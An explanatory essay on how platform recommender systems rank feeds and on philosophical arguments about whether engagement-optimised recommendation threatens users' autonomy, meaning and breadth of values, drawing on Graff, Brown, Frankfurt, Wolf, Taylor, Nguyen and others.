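# How Recommendation Algorithms Affect Users' Values, Horizons and Autonomy over Time

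## What recommender systems do and what they might change in users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, based mostly on records of past behaviour. Recommenders fill the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and the front page of Google News. Unlike a search engine, a recommender doesn't need a query, so users see a list as soon as they open the app. The technique goes back to the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, and most recommenders still find patterns across people, for example that those who liked one item also liked another.

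Billions of people use recommender systems daily. A user's clicks today help determine what they see tomorrow, and this cycle can run for years. Critics fear that it narrows people's interests or changes what they care about without their noticing. It might also introduce them to things they would never have found alone. To judge between these possibilities, we need to know roughly how the systems work and define "change" carefully.

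### Building a feed

Most platforms keep their code private, but in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together a common four-stage design from company blog posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them to be ranked lower later. This usually happens once for all users, while the later stages are personalized.

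Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that might plausibly interest the user. On a feed of followed accounts, the candidates are mostly whatever those accounts have posted since the last visit. On services without followed accounts, such as Netflix, a small, fast model estimates what will interest the user, more roughly than the larger model used in the next stage. Items cut here are never scored by the larger model, so the range of what a user sees depends on this rough selection as well as on the ranking.

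Ranking gives each candidate a number. Models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this user is to like, share or comment on the item, and a formula (some platforms call it a value model) combines the predictions. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity, reproduces the simplified version that Thorburn and colleagues gave:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

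"Pr" stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the item stays on the user's screen. The first four terms predict engagement, meaning measurable responses such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. The last three estimate whether the item belongs to a category the platform wants to rank lower.

Ruth, an invented user, plays the cello in an amateur orchestra. The two candidates for the top of her feed are a twenty-second clip of a dog eating a wedding cake and a lesson on a passage she has been struggling with. The probabilities below are also invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

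| Term | Weight | Dog clip | Points | Cello lesson | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
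| Total | | | 2.29 | | 1.63 |

The dog ranks first, although Ruth would probably spend longer on the lesson and, if asked that evening, would say it had been worth more. The formula doesn't include her answer to that question. The dog ranks first because sharing has a weight of 10, and with any weight below 4 the lesson would come first. People at the company choose such weights, or let software tune them to raise a main metric such as the share of users who keep coming back.

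Real formulas are longer. In August 2026 the social network X published the ranking code for its "For You" feed, including the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code by the developer JOPR, counts about sixty predictions for every post, with a weight of 0.5 on a like, 5 on a reply and 20 on copying the link. This doesn't mean that one reply equals ten likes, because each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of the action, and rare actions need large weights to affect the total at all. The weights also change, and by December the weight on a like was 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the latest release by a user named Mick. Outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

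Re-ranking, the last stage, compares the candidates with one another. Without this stage, posts about a single outrageous news story could fill the screen, because each would score well on its own. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same account. On X, an author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25 per cent. X's code also lifts one little-seen post from a small account towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place. This is a form of exploration, which means showing users items with uncertain appeal to find out whether they like them.

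Platforms have a commercial reason to vary what they recommend. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) explains that less variety may hold attention better in the short term but spoil the experience in the long term. The systems are therefore not designed to profit by showing each person the same thing forever, as the crudest version of the worry assumes. But variety that prevents boredom does not necessarily broaden users' horizons. Ten dog clips from ten different accounts would pass a test of author diversity, though they all cover the same subject.

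### Engagement as a stand-in for preference

A preference is what a person is disposed to choose or enjoy now. Platforms cannot observe preferences, so they record engagement, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines as behaviour in ordinary use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can be loose. Brown imagines a person who scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds at the next. The log contains the same twelve seconds whether the person likes such videos and wants more, found this one eye-catching but considers the whole genre a waste of time, hated it, or looked up because a spouse was speaking.

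Some distortions are systematic. If older people read more slowly, a formula that rewards dwell time will overestimate how much they like what they read. Measures also tend to become worse guides once people act on them, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, creators who know that a formula rewards shares will make things for sharing.

Platform staff know this. Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". A group of industry insiders, several of them at Instagram, make the same point in Lawfare and list survey answers and content freshness among the other signals. Some companies ask a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. This prediction is also a proxy, though perhaps a better one than engagement.

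What users engage with can differ from what they prefer or value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked for them. In a study described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of nineteen basic values and found that posts at odds with a user's own values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts in line with them. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed twenty Americans in their late teens and early twenties who often engaged with low-quality posts they did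 not endorse. The researchers excluded people without this gap, so the interviews help to explain it but cannot show how common it is.

These are good reasons to call engagement a poor proxy, at least for political and news content. But they concern a mismatch at one moment, which could persist for years without the person changing.

### Diet, preferences and values

Suppose the dog clip goes to the top and Ruth watches it. The system uses that view in its next predictions, and similar clips score higher. She never saw the cello lesson, so the system gains no evidence that she would watch it. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. The recommendations can narrow even if Ruth's tastes don't change. After a year, three different things might be true of her.

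The range of videos she watches may have narrowed. In January she watched music, local politics, cookery and occasionally animals, but by December four in five of the videos she watched were about animals. Researchers would say that her individual diversity, the variety of one person's consumption, has fallen. Collective diversity, which is how evenly all users' consumption is spread over the available items, is measured separately and can move in the opposite direction. If a friend gave her an evenly mixed list, though, she would still choose as she did in January.

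Or her preferences may have changed. Given the same mixed list, she now picks the animals and finds the lesson tedious. She might still think music matters more and regret losing the patience for it. Philosophers call the wish to want something else a second-order desire.

A change of values would go deeper. A value is something a person thinks is worth caring about, on reflection and across situations. Stray, Halevy and colleagues borrow the definition "what a person or group of people consider important in life". If Ruth's values have changed, she gives up the orchestra without regret and, when her niece asks about lessons, tells her not to bother. Most of the evidence for such a change would be found outside the app.

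A narrower diet, new preferences and new values can each occur without the others. Ruth could watch as many cello videos as ever but come to care more about the players' fame than their playing, which would be a change in her values but not in the topics she watches. What people want from a feed can also differ from what they value, as when someone who values duty above everything wants jokes after work. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) raises this possibility about its own method, which ranks posts by users' survey answers. Preferences also change for ordinary reasons, such as age, illness or new friends, so even a real shift may not be an effect of the recommender.

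The concerns about Ruth go beyond what she watches. Her horizon is the range of things she knows of, can appreciate and could come to value. It shrinks if she never again encounters anything unfamiliar, and grows if the app one day plays her Georgian choral singing and she loves it. Her autonomy is her ability to govern her life by her own reasons and commitments. It could suffer even if her horizon is wide, for instance if she spends her evenings in a way she has resolved not to. Lock-in is a state in which the interests or values of a person or a whole society have become hard to change. One could test for it by changing Ruth's feed and waiting; if she returned to her cello lessons within two weeks, her interests had not been locked in.

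### From the Daily Me to feedback loops

Concern about personalised media is older than most recommender systems. Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "Daily Me" in the 1995 book *Being Digital* for a virtual newspaper that each reader could tailor to personal taste. In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the idea could threaten democracy, and popularised the term "echo chamber". The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" around 2010 and made it famous with a book and a talk the following year. Unlike readers who tailor their own Daily Me, people in a filter bubble may not know that any selection has taken place. Pariser described two people who searched Google for "BP" and got different results, one seeing investment news and the other news of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. When the journalist Jacob Weisberg had five associates of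 differing politics try similar searches in 2011, their results barely differed.

Anecdotes could not settle the question, and research has also struggled to, partly because "filter bubble" came to mean so many things. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects definitions that include an information network that leaves out relevant voices and a decline over time in the diversity of someone's recommendations. A user whose feed has always been one-sided is in a bubble by the first definition but not by the second. Measures vary just as much, and include the share of visits to news sites of the opposite political slant and the average slant of recommended videos.

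They propose studying feedback loops instead, with consistent measures of what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. "What they think" covers both preferences and values here, so Ruth's case would need a separate measurement of each. The scheme splits the claim that a recommender traps people into three causal claims that experiments can test separately. This makes it harder to skip a step, such as assuming that a narrow feed has changed what the user thinks. If people are unaffected by what they see, it is not obvious what the problem is. The scheme also allows for loops that settle down, which may happen because re-ranking enforces some variety or because people have friends and limited time.

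Only the link from engagement to what appears on the screen lies in the software. The other two run through human psychology and society. Creators also adapt to whatever the system rewards, so the loop can change which items exist as well as which are selected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of American politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found support for each link in at least some setting, though the effects were usually small or varied with context. They knew of no study that had measured the complete loop among real users of a recommender.

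### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on these questions. Philosophical argument can explain what Ruth would lose if her horizon shrank, and why the loss would matter even if she never noticed it, but it cannot establish how often this happens.

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 articles by whether their data came from real users or a simulation, and by whether the researchers compared groups that received different recommendations. Mathematical models and simulations can run the feedback loop between users and recommendations for thousands of rounds and vary one setting at a time, but they depend on strong assumptions, especially about how people respond to what they see. Usage records describe real people, sometimes millions of them. Their main weakness is that researchers can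 seldom use them to separate the software's influence from the user's own choices. Because they record behaviour, they also provide direct evidence of what people consume but only indirect evidence of their values.

Randomised experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, but users influence one another, so changing one group's feed can also affect the control group. Researchers outside the companies also rarely get the access they need, and a trial of a few weeks does not show what happens over years. Surveys are the most direct way to learn what people value, but people's answers shift with the wording of the question and with their wish to make a good impression. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions again much later.

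## The argument that recommendation threatens autonomy

Several philosophers think recommender systems threaten users' autonomy, as when Ruth keeps spending her evenings on clips she has resolved not to watch. They disagree about what exactly is wrong, which affects what an investigator should examine. On some accounts it is the company's intentions, and on others it is how the company's software learns or what happens to users' plans.

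### Manipulation and the missing intention

The most common charge is manipulation, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person doesn't know about it and couldn't easily find out. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes options, but in both cases the target usually knows what is happening, whereas someone who is manipulated finds out afterwards, if at all. By this definition, putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative because it works through a bias that diners don't notice, while a nutrition label is not manipulative.

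Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms autonomy because it can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen or to act for reasons that are not their own. The harm remains even when the manipulator means well, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it. For example, someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause.

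Digital platforms suit this sort of influence, they argue, because records of behaviour reveal a person's particular weaknesses and an app can respond to them at once, whereas a billboard reaches drivers only when they pass it. People also stop noticing an interface they use every day. Their most striking example is an internal Facebook document, exposed by an Australian newspaper in 2017, that described using live activity to work out when teenagers felt "defeated", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements. The document is therefore evidence of a capability rather than its use, and it concerned advertising more than the ranking of posts.

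The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from ideals the manipulators themselves accept, for example that beliefs should be true and emotions should fit the situation. On this account too, manipulation requires an intention. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One’s Own Reasons*, objects that it is unclear who at a social media company has such an intention.

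Graff imagines Alice opening a social network called Sharely one evening and seeing photo after photo of her friends at parties. She starts to feel that she stays in too much. Then an advertisement for a ticket seller appears, and she buys tickets for herself and her friend Brandon to see a band she vaguely likes. The reward for Sharely's software depends on how long users stay on the site and how often they click on advertisements. The software has learnt that users like Alice tend to click on advertisements like this one after seeing posts like these, especially in the evening.

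It is hard to say who intended to exploit Alice's dissatisfaction. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and companies control their public statements too tightly for these to establish what they intend. The philosophers Nys and Engelen saw a manipulative purpose in Google's advice to "consider multiple monetization models", but as Graff replies, a wish for revenue does not show what kind of influence the company means to use. Each employee may have worked on a small part without foreseeing the result. The idea that software itself has intentions is too controversial to support a case for regulation.

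Platforms may still manipulate people even if this objection is right. A company that told its staff in a memo to aim advertisements at teenagers who feel useless would meet both definitions of manipulation. But software that learns from clicks can come to target the same teenagers without any such instruction, and then neither definition applies, even though Alice's evening goes exactly the same way.

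Without any requirement of intention, too much would count as manipulation. If Brandon had messaged Alice about the concert while she was in the same mood, she might have decided just as badly, but he would not have manipulated her, since he knew nothing about her mood. Pepp and colleagues (2022), whose proposal Graff discusses, suggest that an influence counts as manipulation only if the influencer's behaviour occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. Brandon would have sent his message anyway, whereas Sharely's software selected this sequence of posts because it gets people like Alice to click. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a blog post about the proposal, applies it to Instagram's recommendations and specifies that the influence must tend to bypass rational decision-making.

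Graff considers this an improvement but doubts that anyone can explain why a deep neural network produced a particular feed. That doubt seems too broad, because we can often give the general explanation that engineers trained the system to raise clicks. But it remains unclear why users click. Alice might click an advertisement because it plays on her insecurity or just because it reminds her of a band she likes.

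### Graff's autonomy-risk view

Graff therefore focuses on the danger to the user rather than the influencer's state of mind. On the autonomy-risk view, online influence that predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy is wrong if the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. This makes such influence a form of negligence. Similarly, a landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can prove that the exposure caused a particular cancer.

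Studies of exposed people established that asbestos is dangerous. The argument about feeds still lacks comparable support, because Graff offers examples as illustrations and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to future work.

The first of Graff's two conditions for autonomy is the capacity to act for genuine reasons. Philosophers distinguish a normative reason, which really counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, the consideration someone acts on. If a dentist can cure a patient's toothache, the patient has a normative reason to go, even if they don't know the dentist can help. If the dentist bribed their way through dental school and cannot help, a patient who goes in hope of relief has a motivating reason but wrongly thinks it is a good one. A person is autonomous only if their motivating reasons are also normative reasons often enough.

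A feed can interfere with this by presenting falsehoods as facts or by reaching people when their judgement is weak. Heavy use might also weaken the attention and memory that people need to recognise good reasons. Whether Sharely interferes in Alice's case depends on the details. Graff imagines Sharely telling her that her activity suggests an interest in livelier evenings, and Alice agreeing on reflection. She would then be acting for a reason, and would have little to complain of under the first condition.

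The second condition is that a person's decisions fit their broader commitments and plans. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. There are good reasons to go to concerts too, but her decision has given learning French added weight for her. If the feed repeatedly reaches her when a passing mood makes popularity seem urgent, she may act for good reasons and still drift away from what she planned. The software can induce the mood, as the party photos did, or detect and exploit one that began elsewhere.

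One concert does not harm Alice's autonomy, because autonomy on this account depends on a pattern of choices. Coherence also doesn't require her to be single-minded. She can drop French altogether if she does so knowingly.

After failing to get to French for months, she might also start to doubt that she cares about it. Graff's argument therefore concerns values as well as behaviour, because a commitment that someone never acts on may fade. This is plausible, but Graff mentions it only briefly and offers no data on how often it happens.

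Graff thinks two features of the algorithms make these harms likely. They are precise, because scrolling and cursor movements carry information about users' moods that most people would miss. They are also unselective, responding to any mood that raises their target metric. A considerate friend, by contrast, might describe a famine vividly to move someone to donate, but would hold back on learning that the person had decided, after long thought, to give to wildlife conservation.

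Graff cites a 2014 study by Vogel and colleagues, which found that Facebook users tend to compare themselves with people who seem better off and that this lowers their self-esteem. But Graff describes the wider evidence on moods as inconclusive, possibly because individuals differ so much. Graff also acknowledges that the Sharely story simplifies by letting one network control both posts and advertisements. Real platforms tend to use separate algorithms for the two, which should make it harder for software to learn to induce a mood and then use it to sell something. Exploiting a mood that already exists doesn't require this coordination between posts and advertisements.

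### Second-order desires and Brown's authentic self

Commitments are one way to identify which motives are a person's own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed another in 1971, and Sider's course handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another clip, and a second-order desire is about first-order desires. A person's will is the desire that actually leads to action, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

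Ruth wants to watch the dog and also wants to practise the cello. If she wants to act on her desire to practise but watches the dog instead, her will is not free in Frankfurt's sense, even though nobody forced her. Frankfurt's own example is an addict who hates the craving but gives in to it. A "wanton", who doesn't care which desires they act on, never has this conflict.

Brown uses Frankfurt's distinction in an account of authenticity, or being true to oneself. One part is volitional alignment, which means acting on desires one endorses on reflection. A lawyer who chose law to please her parents and longs to paint lacks it. The other part is self-understanding, since the lawyer must recognise whose wishes she has been following before she can achieve this alignment. Brown allows that authenticity may have further parts, such as the link to publicly shared values that the philosopher Charles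 Taylor requires.

Brown concludes that feeds damage volitional alignment by design, because they rely on signals, such as the twelve-second pause, that are poor evidence of second-order desires. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to inferring people's preferences from their choices.

Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) as evidence that people's use of their phones conflicts with what they want for themselves. The experiment let participants set screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance. It does not show that recommendation is the cause,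 because people might want the same limits on an app that shows posts in chronological order.

The reasoning also has a gap, because software that cannot detect second-order desires will not necessarily frustrate them. A feed might put Ruth's cello lesson first without any information about her ideals. Ranking by engagement would systematically frustrate such desires only if the items people engage with most were, fairly often, ones they wish they didn't want. That is easy to believe of clickbait but harder to believe of, say, recommended music.

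A deeper problem is that Frankfurt's test concerns only how a person's desires relate to one another. If two years of clips led Ruth to stop caring about the orchestra and to approve of her new evenings, her desires would be fully aligned. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that on such a view even addicts may count as autonomous if they want their craving to guide them. A test of volitional alignment therefore cannot detect a thorough change of values, the outcome that critics of recommendation fear most.

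Graff's first condition is partly an answer to this problem. The standard example is a "deferential wife", whose upbringing has taught her to want only what serves her husband. Her desires agree with one another, but she may still fail to respond to reasons she has. Anyone who applies this test to Ruth must say what makes a reason good, or which ways of arriving at one are fair, and philosophers disagree about both.

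Brown also finds reason for hope, because a feed can prompt people to ask who they are. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix suggested more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". Another philosopher, Casey Doyle, has argued that people who let algorithms tell them what they think or feel stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that this applies to people who defer without thinking, such as someone who announces "I'm angry" because a wristband has detected it. House instead took the recommendations as a reason to think about her sexuality and reached her own conclusion.

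But the question can rest on a mistake. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her relatives. The software was responding mainly to her address in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live, so she has changed her life to overcome a trait she may not have. Because of cases like this, Brown calls for recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations. House's story shows that feeds can lead to self-knowledge, but neither case shows how often they do so or how often they mislead.

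### How recommendation can support autonomy

Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that because people have limited time, memory and patience, filtering out irrelevant options can help them choose in line with their own interests and goals. A catalogue of ten million songs does not by itself make listeners free, since they cannot compare every song, but they can give proper thought to a few. In Graff's terms, filtering would make users more responsive to reasons.

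A suggestion also isn't manipulative just because nobody asked for it, or because it leads people to something they would not otherwise have found. If an app introduces Ruth to Georgian choral singing and she loves it, the discovery is as much hers as if another cellist had recommended it. Recommenders can also help people pursue aims they have thought about, such as better health. And since people often misjudge their own motives, Bonicalzi and colleagues suggest that a record of their behaviour may sometimes show them their tastes more accurately.

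Relying on others is often reasonable. Bonicalzi and colleagues think autonomy includes knowing when to defer to a reliable source, and that people who reject expert advice and insist on doing their own research misunderstand it, though they may feel independent. A recommender that selected trustworthy material for busy readers would support their autonomy.

Bonicalzi and colleagues also reject the idea that the self is immune to outside influence. A large body of psychology, much of it contested in its details, suggests that the wording of a choice, social expectations and even trivial features of a situation affect what people do. If any outside influence on a decision destroyed autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. They still take seriously the risks of manipulation and weaker critical thinking, and they worry that users may come to see themselves through the system's categories, for instance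 as fans of a genre that never meant much to them. They conclude that designers should weigh these risks, since getting rid of recommenders would be inconvenient or impossible.

The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that laws, schools and markets have always made some choices easier than others, as recommenders do now, and that people can plan their lives partly because such structures exist. But it also argues that recommenders "simulate" taste, so users pick from a list of plausible answers when they might once have worked out what to look for, and they may deliberate less readily for lack of practice. The essay does not measure whether this happens. Good bookshops also offer customers a selection, and few people think browsing in them has made them worse at choosing.

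Brown makes a similar point about taste and character. Friends recommend books and partners, travellers follow guidebooks to the same neighbourhoods, and relatives talk people into careers. People were "recommended selves" long before software was involved, and advertisers were creating desires for profit well before they could personalise anything.

### What is different about algorithms

Several supposed differences between recommenders and other influences are weaker than they look. Recommenders are opaque, but newspaper editors seldom explain what they left out, and friends influence one another's tastes without either side noticing. Recommenders serve someone else's commercial interests, but so do shop displays. Recommenders also use personal information, but a close friend knows more of what matters about a person.

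The scale of recommendation is a better reason to think it threatens autonomy. The Cosmos Institute estimates that algorithms already mediate about a fifth of waking life, based on a figure of five hours a day on social media, streaming video and music, and it assumes that recommenders steer two-thirds of that time. The estimate is rough, but if autonomy depends on patterns of choice, a daily influence deserves more attention than an occasional one.

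The most persuasive difference, which Graff describes, is that software has detailed information about passing moods but takes no account of lasting commitments. Friends tend to be the other way round. Brandon might miss that Alice is feeling insecure tonight, but he could easily know about her French and ask how it is going. Friends and relatives can also give reasons. In one of Brown's examples, a mother asks her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. He can think about the question and argue with her. A feed usually supplies an item without giving reasons for it.

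A pushy salesperson also reads customers' moods and ignores their plans, but customers know what a salesperson is for and can leave the shop. Sharely is there whenever Alice picks up her phone, adjusts to her every response and places advertisements among news of her friends. This is a difference of degree, which is all Graff's argument needs. Nys and Engelen object that people seldom act fully rationally anyway. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, so we should compare how autonomous people are with the feed and how autonomous they would be without it.

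The technology doesn't make the combination inevitable. A recommender that asked Alice about her plans for the month, and relied substantially on her answer, would be less like the salesperson and more like Brandon.

### Applying the arguments to a real system

An investigator trying to show that a platform manipulates users, in Susser and colleagues' sense, would need evidence that people there knew of a weakness in users and chose to exploit it, and that users could not easily have found out. Internal messages might show the knowledge and the choice, but the loss of autonomy would need separate proof. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that a person can be successfully manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so only empirical testing can show whether manipulation leads to a loss of autonomy.

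Applying the account that Pepp and colleagues propose requires access to the software. Engineers could remove the signals that indicate mood and see whether Alice still gets the ticket advertisement. If she does, and so do similar users who are content, her insecurity probably doesn't explain why she was shown it. If the advertisement disappears, the engineers would still have to check whether it had worked by bypassing her judgement.

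To test Graff's second condition, researchers could ask people how they mean to spend their free evenings, randomly assign them to an engagement-ranked feed or a plainer one, and count how many evenings go as planned over several months. If the engagement-ranked group consistently followed its plans less often than the other group, that would count as lost coherence. To test the first condition, researchers could tell users why an item had appeared and ask whether they still stood by what they did in response. To call the company negligent, one would also have to show that it could have predicted the harm and had a workable alternative.

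To support Brown's complaint about frustrated desires, researchers would need a record of what users want to want, collected separately from clicks, and evidence that the ranking pulls behaviour further from those wants than another feed would. To study self-understanding, they could compare users' beliefs about why they saw a recommendation with the inputs that produced it, which would immediately reveal Farah's mistake.

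Defenders of recommendation have to meet the same standard. If recommenders support autonomy, people who use them should carry out more of their plans, or find more things they are later glad to have found. Being glad later is ambiguous evidence, though, because the feed may have changed the standards people judge by. Researchers would need to know what users cared about beforehand, and to ask those who had changed whether they still approved of the change once they learnt how it had happened.

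## The argument that recommendation threatens meaning and breadth of values

Suppose researchers showed Ruth how two years of recommendations had led her from the orchestra to animal clips, and she didn't mind. Her plans and second-order desires now fit the way she spends her evenings, so she might pass most tests of autonomy, and she would say in a survey that she was satisfied. Some people will conclude that nothing is wrong. Anyone who thinks she has lost something must explain what, without claiming that someone tricked her.

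Several philosophers offer an explanation, though most of them were not writing about recommender systems.

### Worth and significance

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) treats meaning as a good separate from both happiness and morality. People have it when they love something worthy of love and engage with it actively. One of Wolf's examples is a cellist who practises for the sake of the music, though no duty requires it and it may take more time than is good for the cellist.

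In Greek myth, the gods make Sisyphus roll a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods giving him a drug, out of pity, that makes him love stone-rolling above everything else. Taylor thought this would turn a terrible existence into a very good one. Wolf disagrees because the work still achieves nothing, and can think of only two ways Sisyphus might find it fulfilling. Either the drug makes him see something in the stone that isn't there, or it has dulled his mind so that he no longer compares the task with anything better. Either way, he is worse off in one respect, however happy he feels.

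Animal clips are less pointless than the stone. Wolf expects that almost anything many people have valued for a long time has some value, and she does not object to an occasional sudoku. The concern is whether an activity merits the time someone gives it when they could be doing other things. Twenty minutes of clips after work would be fine, but four hours every evening might not be. Because meaning requires active engagement, a feed full of excellent cello videos would not by itself replace playing the cello.

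In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Charles Taylor (1991) argues that the modern ideal of being true to oneself presupposes what he calls a horizon of significance. Things matter only against this background, which makes their importance intelligible. Nobody can just decide, or feel, that wiggling their toes in warm mud is the most significant thing a person can do. They would need an explanation, perhaps that mud is the element of the world spirit, and the explanation could be wrong. Choosing something, such as steak over poutine for lunch, doesn't make it important either. Choosing one's own life is a worthwhile ideal only because some choices matter more than others, and that depends on things beyond the chooser, such as history, other people's needs or God.

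A horizon in Taylor's sense differs from the range of things Ruth knows of and could come to value. Someone who samples a hundred genres may have no idea why any of them would matter. A hermit may know of few things but have a strong sense of why they do. A feed could affect both the horizon and the range. Ranking formulas put everything on one scale of predicted response, so the cello lesson and the dog clip differ only in their total scores. If Ruth came to see her own options that way, like a choice between steak and poutine, her horizon would have weakened even if the range had not narrowed.

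That is speculation, and an older explanation competes with it. Taylor traces the worry about flattened, narrowed lives to the nineteenth-century writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who blamed democratic individualism.

### Value capture

C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a more specific way of losing values. A person whose values are rich, or still forming, enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, usually a number. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to them. Two friends of Nguyen's relative skipped operas and dinners on a European holiday because they had not met their Fitbit step goals. Nguyen's usual online example, also mentioned in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), is someone who joins a social network to connect with people and becomes preoccupied with the numbers.

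Value capture can leave a person's stated values unchanged. An academic may still sincerely claim to pursue truth and understanding, but judge every article by its citation count. This academic would answer a survey about values the same way as before.

Nguyen objects that the borrowed value fits people badly, not that it undermines their autonomy, since people often buy a Fitbit because they want it to motivate them. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people try out goals, notice whether they feel engaged or bored, and adjust. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual aim of completing harder climbs, was miserable, then aimed at elegant movement instead and loved it. People can't make such adjustments to a metric that has to mean the same thing for millions of people. Nguyen describes captured people as "simplified". They may be wholehearted and energetic, so they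 need not feel any inner conflict.

This argument applies to numbers that users can see. Ruth cannot adopt the platform's weight of 10 on shares as her own standard if she doesn't know about it. But if she posts videos of herself playing, she might start choosing pieces for the likes they bring, and the ranking could reinforce this by showing the popular ones to more people.

Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants used to weigh the schools' different missions, but after a magazine began publishing rankings, most seemed to care directly about rank. This is good evidence that a metric can displace other values, but it doesn't show how often like counts have that effect.

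### Trying to become different

Values can also change for the better, and a feed might hinder that. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers experiences that teach people something they could not have learnt otherwise and also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but you can't know what it would be like for you, and your tastes may change. You therefore can't choose by predicting which life will satisfy you more. Paul thinks having a child is similar, and suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

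The philosopher Agnes Callard pays more attention to what happens before and after the choice. According to a review of her 2018 book *Aspiration* in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, she rejects the idea that a person makes a single decision and the change then unfolds by itself. Thomason points out in another review that people who become parents have usually imagined parenthood, tried to learn about it and spent time around children first.

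In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard describes aspiration as a kind of learning. A student who wants to love classical music can't yet explain what is good about it. She may be listening partly for a grade, but this embarrasses her and she hopes to find a better reason. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", because it appeals partly to what she cares about now and partly to what she will care about later. Ambitious people, such as those who want to make a million dollars, believe they already know why they want their goal. Aspirants repeat exercises without knowing what "right" would be, and do work they don't always enjoy. They also have to resist easier pleasures, such as television and internet surfing, and messages that what they want is "not for you".

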